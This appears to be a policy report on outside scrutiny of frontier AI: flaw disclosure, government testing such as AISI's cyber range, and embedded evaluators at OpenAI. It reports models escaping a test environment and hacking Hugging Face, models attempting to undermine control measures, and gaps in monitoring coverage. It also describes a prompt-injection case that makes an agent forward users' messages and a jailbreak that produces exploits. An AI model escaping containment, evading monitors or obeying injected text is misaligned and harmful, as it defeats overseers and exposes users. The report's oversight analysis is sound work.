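These programmes pay people for work that the public bounties exclude, and they let the developer keep dangerous details private. They are much less useful to someone who wants to tell the public that a safeguard doesn't work. The developer also chooses the members. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped applicants, and said that some applicants never got an answer.

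### One flaw, from discovery to publication

Suppose a university researcher finds that hidden text on a web page can make an AI agent forward its user's private messages to a stranger. The attack works in 12 of 20 attempts on Developer A's agent and 6 of 20 on Developer B's. The researcher uses test accounts and invented messages, so no real person's privacy is at risk. The researcher stops testing once the pattern is clear.

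A researcher who finds a flaw has to work out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The survey found little sign that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so researchers often had to fill in several forms.

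FLARE-AI is meant to connect the existing systems through a single open-source form that can go to many recipients. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the 49 experts who advised on it. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Our researcher answers no, yes and no, and then gets questions about possible attackers. (If the last answer were yes, the form would direct the researcher to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.) The researcher also enters the exact model version and how they accessed it, which developers need to reproduce the problem.

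On 2 March the researcher sends the report to both developers and to CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws. The researcher leaves the public databases for later. Developer A replies within three working days, the target that OpenAI and Anthropic both set for security reports. It fixes the flaw in April and asks the researcher to try the attack again. Developer B makes the attack rarer but can't eliminate it. On 31 May, after 90 days, the researcher publishes the finding but leaves out the exact hidden text, because Developer B's users are still exposed.

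This is the intended process, but much of it depends on goodwill. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's policy sets a date after which a researcher may publish regardless. OpenAI allows itself more freedom when it finds flaws in other companies' software, and may publish if the other company "has not acted with appropriate diligence". Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

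Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that made Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, supply a working exploit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is also said to have discussed the issue with US officials (ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*). On 12 June 2026 the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Access returned on 1 July.

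Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak had exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models. It has since opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks related to hacking and drafted a scale for their severity. A jailbreak scores higher if attackers can easily obtain it, so publishing the method can raise its score.

### What carries over from software security

Software companies have learned over the years to accept reports of security flaws from outsiders. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI rewarded people for finding 409 flaws through its security bounty program between April 2023 and March 2026. Much of the practice suits AI unchanged, including private reports, credit for the finder, an agreed publication date, and a neutral body to coordinate when several companies share a flaw.

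A programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code, but Piao and colleagues quote Google as saying that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". A 90-day deadline before publication gives a company time to repair a flaw. If no repair is possible, the deadline only postpones the researcher's choice between publishing a method that still works and keeping quiet about it. Publishing the result without the method is often a reasonable compromise, although other researchers then can't check it.

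AI flaws are also probabilistic. OpenAI's rule for hijacked agents sets a threshold of half of attempts, so the attack on Developer B's agent, which worked 30% of the time, would not qualify. If 10,000 such agents read the page, about 3,000 would forward their users' messages. A company needs some threshold to keep out reports of one-off oddities, but half is high for an attack that takes almost no effort to repeat.

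Companies also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Any developer would treat a way to steal another customer's data as a security failure, but some may have no rule against a model giving bad medical advice. FLARE-AI accepts reports of both, though developers can still decline to act on them.

### Why developers set limits

Developers' main worry is that attackers will pose as researchers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* records 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, about 7,900 a day, which is too many for any team to interview the people behind them about their motives. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor would protect only those who could show afterwards that they had followed the rules, so it would not help attackers in court.

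That answer works well for lawsuits but less well for suspensions, because instructions for making a pathogen can't be taken back if the researcher is later found to have acted in bad faith. Developers could reasonably give legal protection to every good-faith researcher while exempting only vetted ones from the automatic blocks on the most dangerous topics. Someone other than the developer should then do at least some of the vetting.

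The workload is also a problem, because developers' staff have to read every report. Anthropic reserves the right to close false or purely theoretical ones written by AI. A standard form would reduce the work, as would having universities vouch for their own researchers, though the universities would then take on part of it. As an easier first step, Davidson and colleagues suggest a standard "Research Use" addendum to developers' terms, which would permit genuine research under ethical oversight and at least let honest researchers know what is allowed.

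Privacy is the easiest objection to a safe harbor to answer. A careless tester could expose other customers' conversations, but the main proposals already forbid researchers from seeking out other people's data, and most tests of a model's behaviour don't need any. Privacy is a much stronger concern when researchers ask for records of how people use a model, but a safe harbor would not give them those records.

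## Government institutes that test models

Government institutes can sometimes test a model before launch with its safeguards off, whereas a researcher with an ordinary customer account has to wait until launch and test it with the safeguards on. Taxpayers pay for the institutes' work, not developers. The best-known institutes are AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States. Neither can legally require a developer to hand over a model, so they test what developers agree to give them.

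The UK government set up AISI after hosting the first international AI safety summit in 2023. It began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and also runs the research grants described earlier. AISI is not a regulator, so it can't order a company to postpone a launch. Its influence comes from its budget of £66 million a year, its technical staff, and developers' interest in their findings.

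CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and standards and has no regulatory powers. It began in 2023 as a "safety institute". In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release. It changed its name in 2025 and appears to have done so again since, because in October 2026 NIST's centre signed *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

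### A test from start to finish

In late 2026 AISI tested how well OpenAI's models could break into a company's network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute first spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional research company. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in each of its earlier networks, but it planted none in Zero Energy.

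OpenAI supplied a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November with its cyber safeguards off. The model started on a computer connected to the network but had no account there. It had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help. OpenAI launched the model about a week after the tests, and AISI published its report on 1 December. AISI also tested two earlier OpenAI models on the same network.

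| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The earlier calculation for clean tests also works for successes. A model that succeeds with probability p will succeed 12 times in a row with probability p¹². That equals 5% when p is about 78%, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 100%. But all 12 runs were on one network, so they are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed on others.

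At the median cost, 12 runs come to about $2,000 of model use, far less than the cost of five months of specialists' work. Time was a tighter limit than money. Twelve runs of this length could not fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. A tester who found a mistake in the set-up on the third day would have had little chance to start again.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI disclosed this mistake along with several other limits. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack. One standard Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The simulated organisation, Zero Energy, also had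 no cloud services, which most real organisations rely on.

Other limits suggest the test understated the danger. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could each have improved the models' results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get from them.

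AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models. An outside body had reached the same judgement as OpenAI using a test that OpenAI did not design, a check that most system cards lack. The report did not appear until almost three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale.

The report also showed how quickly models were improving. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an attack on the institute's small, weakly defended network in April. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Once a model breaks into a network every time, testers can still use that network to compare the speed and cost of later models, but not to tell whether they are more likely to succeed. AISI has so far reported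 Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models too.

### How Britain lost access

AISI's access came into doubt on 24 September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The White House reportedly wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". The Politico story relied on two unnamed people, one of them a senior administration official, according to the Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

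According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), Anthropic had already declined to submit another model to AISI within the previous month. One of the models affected was Claude Mythos 5.1.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position on Britain's testing of AI models. Reuters relayed the story but received no immediate reply from President Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The Telegraph credited lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to Butcher's summary in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). Butcher describes the original instruction as an order, whereas Reuters describes it as a request.

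AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November is better evidence of resumed access, at least to OpenAI's models, than any of these reports. The test doesn't prove that the White House dropped its condition, because American agencies could have reviewed the model before AISI did.

The episode showed that AISI depends on foreign companies whose own government has more influence over them than Britain does, a weakness that a larger budget would not fix. Parliament could require developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. That would give AISI a legal claim to access, but a developer could respond by launching later in Britain than elsewhere.

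### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The American review is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing models.

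If a model scores above a secret threshold on the classified test, the director of the NSA can designate it a "covered frontier model". The government then asks a participating developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. OpenAI took less than 30 days to go from its first warning about GPT-6 Astra to general release.

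Developers can decline to take part. The order expressly disclaims any power to create licensing or preclearance requirements (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). An agency that found something alarming would therefore have to persuade the developer to delay release or find another law to use. The classified test is also limited to hacking, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not make a model "covered".

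The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the measures or the start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). It had still not released the framework on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the secrecy, as Hale reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026).

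Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it doesn't justify hiding the rules on who takes part and how the agencies decide. AISI told its readers about Zero Energy's flaws, but nobody outside government can look for similar flaws in a classified test.

Under Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, the Department of Defense would appoint the assessors for this process from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order leaves undefined.

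Liu accepts that another layer of assessment would take time and money. A harder problem is that the NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which already has contracts with these centres, so the centres might hesitate to tell the NSA that its test was poor. The proposal would probably be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

### Should governments do most of the auditing?

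A government has the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear from a new model, and it can change the law in response to what its testers find. A private auditor can judge whether a company has met a standard, but it has no democratic authority to choose the standard.

Governments also have information that private auditors lack. An auditor judging whether a developer's security would stop a hostile state needs to know what such states can do, and much of that is secret. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies could not prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models. Officials with security clearance can check such a judgement against intelligence reports. Governments can also act quickly on results. The NCSC helped review Zero Energy and then, when the models broke in, urged organisations to reassess their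 defences.

A state institute doesn't need developers' fees either, so it can publish an unwelcome result without losing a client. But it can still lose access, which may give it a similar reason to be tactful.

One practical argument against government auditing is that institutes would struggle to hire the few available specialists on public salaries. Another is that they may be too slow. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, roughly half the time that AISI needed to build one test. An audit of a company's safety practices would involve far more work than a hacking test, and an institute would have to repeat it at every developer.

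Political pressure can make government testing more lenient or more demanding. A government that wants its companies to win a technological race may prefer not to hear that a model is dangerous, and a government that dislikes a particular company may demand more from it than from its rivals. The Boeing case showed that even a well-established regulator can side with a manufacturer against the regulator's own experts.

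Concentrated power is the more troubling objection for models like Astra. The NSA protects American government networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it has a use for the abilities it tests for. Such an agency might want to keep a dangerous model from the public but have access to it itself. If it also set the standard, kept the results secret and had no outside reviewer, nobody could easily tell whether it was judging safety or pursuing its own interests.

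One compromise is to have private auditors work under public supervision. In one version, private organisations would inspect developers' records, run standard tests and write the reports. A public body would set the standards, decide who may audit, repeat some of the work and keep the classified tests for itself. American policy already leans slightly this way. In voluntary guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to work with independent external auditors and evaluators, even though two of the three agencies have a leading role in the classified tests.

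Repeating a random sample of audits could save a public body a great deal of work if each audit firm carried out many audits, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Suppose the public body repeats one audit in five. A firm that carried out ten careless audits would have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ chance, or about 89%, of having at least one of them checked. A firm that audited just two developers in a year, as might happen with so few of them, would have only a 36% chance. To deter carelessness, the public body would have to repeat most audits, and it would need nearly as many experts as if it did the work itself.

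The compromise therefore reduces the government's need for staff by less than it first appears. A supervisor of AI auditors would need people who can run a test like Zero Energy themselves. That is a good reason to keep institutes such as AISI and CAISI even if private firms do most of the auditing.

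## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes this arrangement, in which outside teams have examined early checkpoints before launch since GPT-4, using their own methods to study abilities such as hacking and working for long periods without help. By 2026 several evaluators had concluded that they also needed to see how developers train, use and monitor their models.

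### Why evaluators asked to move inside

Developers' own staff often use a new model long before the public can. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples of what could go wrong in that period. A model working against its makers might start running inside the company without oversight, or tamper with its successor's training.

Other risks depend on a company's procedures, so no test of a model can reveal them. Suppose a developer has software that monitors its models at work and catches 99% of dangerous actions in the systems it covers. Some teams never connected their systems, so it covers only 80% of the company's internal use. If dangerous actions are equally common everywhere, the software catches about 79% of them (0.99 × 0.80) and misses 208 in every 1,000, compared with 10 if it covered all internal use. An outsider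 who tested only the software would report the 99%. To find the gap in coverage, someone has to look at the company's systems and talk to the people who run them.

Apollo's other reason is evaluation awareness, which matters less when an evaluator can read records of the model's ordinary work.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was an early step toward having outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models, with full chains of thought, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whole companies, not single models, and designed the exercise to be independent of launch dates. It wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies approved which confidential details it could disclose.

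### What the companies promised in September

Two months after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the heads of several developers called for embedded evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the first to pledge them "employee-level access", and that Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Altman's own words on 12 September were "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

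Neither phrase has a precise meaning. A new recruit and a head of research are both employees but can see very different things. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) interpreted the companies' promises of such access as covering training, evaluation and deployment, which would include most of a developer's technical work.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also publicly supported embedding evaluators. At Anthropic, the most visible result so far is a METR report, published in November, on how much AI speeds up the company's development of new models. NPR cites the report as an example of what outsiders have helped to reveal, but its publication doesn't prove that METR had employee-level access.

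OpenAI published principles for outside assessors on 22 September. It wrote that their access should let them "challenge our assumptions" and "identify risks we may have missed". Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles rely on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, including the conditions and assumptions behind it. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity.

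OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence in a safety case holds up and whether staff followed the case's conditions. This gives outsiders specific claims they can try to refute. But OpenAI's principles also let developers request redactions and fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

### Five conditions for credible embedding

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which appeared on 18 September. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and people who work for evaluators such as Transluce and METR. The evaluators have an interest in generous terms, since they would do the work. The signatories wanted every frontier developer to embed evaluators on at least these conditions:

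1. Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and pays them nothing that depends on their findings.
2. Developers embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the developer's board and publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process. That process protects only intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety.
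4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. This includes the systems, data, tools and offices that senior risk staff use, and candid one-to-one conversations with employees.

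The signatories also wanted conditions like these to become standard and enforceable. They cited AEF-1, the forum's standard on minimum operating conditions for evaluators, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio had already begun to use. Transluce plans to use it in its report on OpenAI to document the conditions it worked under. A shared format makes it easier to compare evaluators' access, but it can't force developers to grant access.

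### The dismissals at OpenAI

Less than three weeks after Altman's promise, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

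Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident, and did not disclose the specific violations.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they leaked a story to the press about OpenAI's models becoming harder to monitor. Korbak says that OpenAI was still writing its rules for working with METR during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had discussed safety commitments with people at other companies. He says that senior colleagues knew, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

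An executive had given Wang access to their email for recruiting. The IT department didn't remove the access when she no longer needed it, though she says she had asked it to. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and says she reported this to the executive within minutes.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said that the breach went beyond what the three had disclosed and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

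The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true. If the rules were changing during the investigation, Korbak could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule that OpenAI considered clear. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

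The dismissals matter to embedded evaluators, whatever the reason for them, because evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records to look at. An employee who doesn't know what might get them fired will probably say less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify reducing outsiders' access. OpenAI replied that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with assessors, and it announced them five weeks later.

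### Who does what in OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord on AI and did not mention Altman's pledge.

Apollo Research has the largest announced team, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control, and whether OpenAI would notice. The work covers training, evaluations and the company's internal use of models, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team can put in roughly 4,000 hours over the four months, compared with 240 hours for the testers in the much narrower sandbagging experiment.

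METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run and read the monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess the systems that monitor its models.

Transluce is spending six weeks on OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, starting in early December. It is mainly checking how well the company's tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.

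Goodfire's researchers study what happens inside a model as it works. They will help OpenAI find and fix problems in training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. By the definitions used earlier, the arrangement is closer to consultancy than to a check.

### The terms

Each evaluator's access depends on the question it is studying. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one agreement. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' full chains of thought. They can also review selected evaluations, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They may ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to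 grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

The work takes place at OpenAI's offices, on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI pays for the computing but pays Transluce and its staff nothing. Each embedded person needs OpenAI's approval in advance, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". In financial auditing, a cooling-off period makes auditors wait before taking certain jobs with a client. Such a small field plainly needs something similar. Balesni helped found Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, and Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute.

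The rules for talking to staff are tighter. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can ask OpenAI to approve more people. NPR reports that if someone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Even when a conversation with an employee is approved, Apollo can publish what the employee says only if it can establish the fact independently or if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two days. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's records and publish that. Without access to the records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but could not repeat the engineer's remark as a finding.

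This rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be wrong or exaggerate. It also gives OpenAI some control over the facts that are hardest to find in records, such as whether a manager told a team to ignore a warning.

OpenAI can read Transluce's report before release and request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so these grounds are much broader than the open letter's list of permitted reasons. Apollo's terms bar redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and both evaluators can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. A reader would then know that evidence was missing, but not how serious it was.

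If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly if that process fails, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most important restriction. Evaluators asked to work inside the companies partly because of the risks from such models. Transluce can still examine at least one of them and report its findings to the board committee.

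### How the pilot compares with the five conditions

| Condition | Terms of the pilot | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Largely for Transluce, doubtful for Goodfire |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Four organisations, each with its own subject | Largely |
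| Openness and publication | Evaluators can describe their limits, and Transluce can reach a board committee; redaction rules are broad, and results on internal-only models stay private | Partly |
| Protection from retaliation | Transluce can appeal to the committee and has no fee to lose, but OpenAI controls future access | Partly |
| Access like that of privileged employees | Selected models and records, and restricted contact with staff | No |

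The fourth condition is harder to judge than the others because a developer can punish an evaluator by denying it future access, not only by suing it or withholding a fee. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment with deeper access, but they have not finalised the details with OpenAI, so Transluce has a reason to keep OpenAI's goodwill during the pilot.

### The critics' case

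Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo calls its own access "scoped" and the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. So the critics and at least two of the evaluators agree that OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack messages. The limited access to employees concerned Von Arx because they "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator that receives only the documents it requests may never learn that a more important one exists.

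Korbak called the original pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. He has a personal dispute with the company, but he knows from the Hugging Face investigation what an outside evaluator needs from its staff.

In December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That would be much narrower than the work Apollo announced in November. If he is right, Apollo may not be able to answer some of its questions with confidence.

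### Why OpenAI set limits, and why evaluators accepted them

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said these assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". OpenAI has good reasons to start cautiously, because an embedded evaluator can learn how it trains its models and may later work with a competitor. Access to Slack is particularly difficult because Slack mixes safety discussions with personal matters, legal advice and commercial plans.

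Those reasons support some of the limits better than others. A company can keep its trade secrets without approving in advance which employees an evaluator may talk to. OpenAI could have explained in September that full access would take time. The lack of standards is also a weaker excuse than it sounds, since the AI Evaluator Forum published its five conditions two months before the pilot. Those conditions leave some practical details open, but they settle whether evaluators should be able to speak candidly to relevant staff.

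The evaluators accepted because the pilot still gives them information that outsiders could not normally get. Transluce calls it "a first step". Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the open letter eight weeks before Transluce announced the agreement, which fell short of what the letter called for. Apollo Research considered it essential to be able to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Such explanations make a restricted assessment less likely to mislead, if people read them as well as the conclusion.

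Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it and the partners are credible, but he insists that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems fair. If the evaluators had refused, OpenAI might have improved its terms, or it might have chosen less demanding partners. The risk in accepting is that other developers will copy the pilot's restrictions and call the result employee-level access.

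### Access is not yet evidence

An evaluator could work inside a company with full access and still produce nothing that helps a reader judge whether a model is safe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluation results are useful.

One difficulty for evaluators is choosing what to examine. Suppose a serious problem appears in one in 20 of a developer's many training runs. An evaluator who examines one run at random has a 95% chance of picking one without the problem. With five runs, the chance that none has the problem is still 77% (0.95⁵). The evaluator would need 14 runs to have a better than even chance of including one that does.

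METR's first assessment covers one run, OpenAI's largest of its kind. METR and OpenAI did not pick it at random, and its size may make it the most informative one to study. If METR found nothing wrong, that would be reassuring about that run but would be little evidence about smaller runs or how OpenAI trains its next model. If METR found a serious problem, that one run would be enough to show that OpenAI's own tests had missed something.

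Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. OpenAI's pilot partly follows this approach. One claim Apollo is checking is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To test it, Apollo needs to know how much of the internal use OpenAI recorded, how OpenAI's systems chose which records to flag, and whether anyone removed records beforehand. Finding no subversion in an unknown fraction of the records can't confirm the claim.

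Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on how companies develop their models. A board committee that receives Transluce's full findings could press OpenAI to change its tests, but readers will see only the public version. If that version describes weaknesses, readers can check whether OpenAI fixes them before Transluce returns.

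## How an audit of an AI company would work

Each evaluator in OpenAI's pilot studies one part of the company. A full audit would combine such findings into a conclusion about how well the whole company manages its risks. Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for such an audit in January 2026, alongside the launch of the auditing institute AVERI. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute mainly aims to make auditing possible rather than to be the auditor, though it plans some pilot audits.

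Under the plan, auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended harmful behaviour, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. The plan leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

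Brundage and colleagues checked these categories against the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered every incident except those that did little harm or did not involve frontier AI. That is reassuring about familiar harms, but the database can't include kinds of catastrophe that haven't happened yet.

### Why audit the company and not one model

An auditor can be right about one model and still mislead readers about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

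The auditor may examine only the safest product. A developer runs many models at once, including unfinished versions, internal tools and versions made for particular customers. The public chatbot may be well protected while an internal model has weaker filters and permission to do more.

The product may also change after the test, even if the model's weights stay the same. The developer might connect a new tool, loosen a filter, or send some users' questions to a different model at busy times. Any of these changes could make the test results outdated.

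Parts that are each safe can combine into an unsafe system. A model might refuse to plan an attack but answer ten innocent-looking questions, sent from different accounts, whose answers together amount to a plan. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use.

Finally, the company may protect its own secrets badly even if it protects its public service well. Thieves who copied the model's weights could run it without any of the filters the auditor had tested. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

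To avoid these errors, the lead auditor would look at the company's models and the systems around them, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes decisions and under what pressures. Unexplained computing in the hardware records could mean that the company has a model the auditor doesn't know about. An audit could still concentrate on one area, as long as the report explained how that area related to the rest of the company.

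### The four AI Assurance Levels

Examining everything in depth would take years, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor accepts fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
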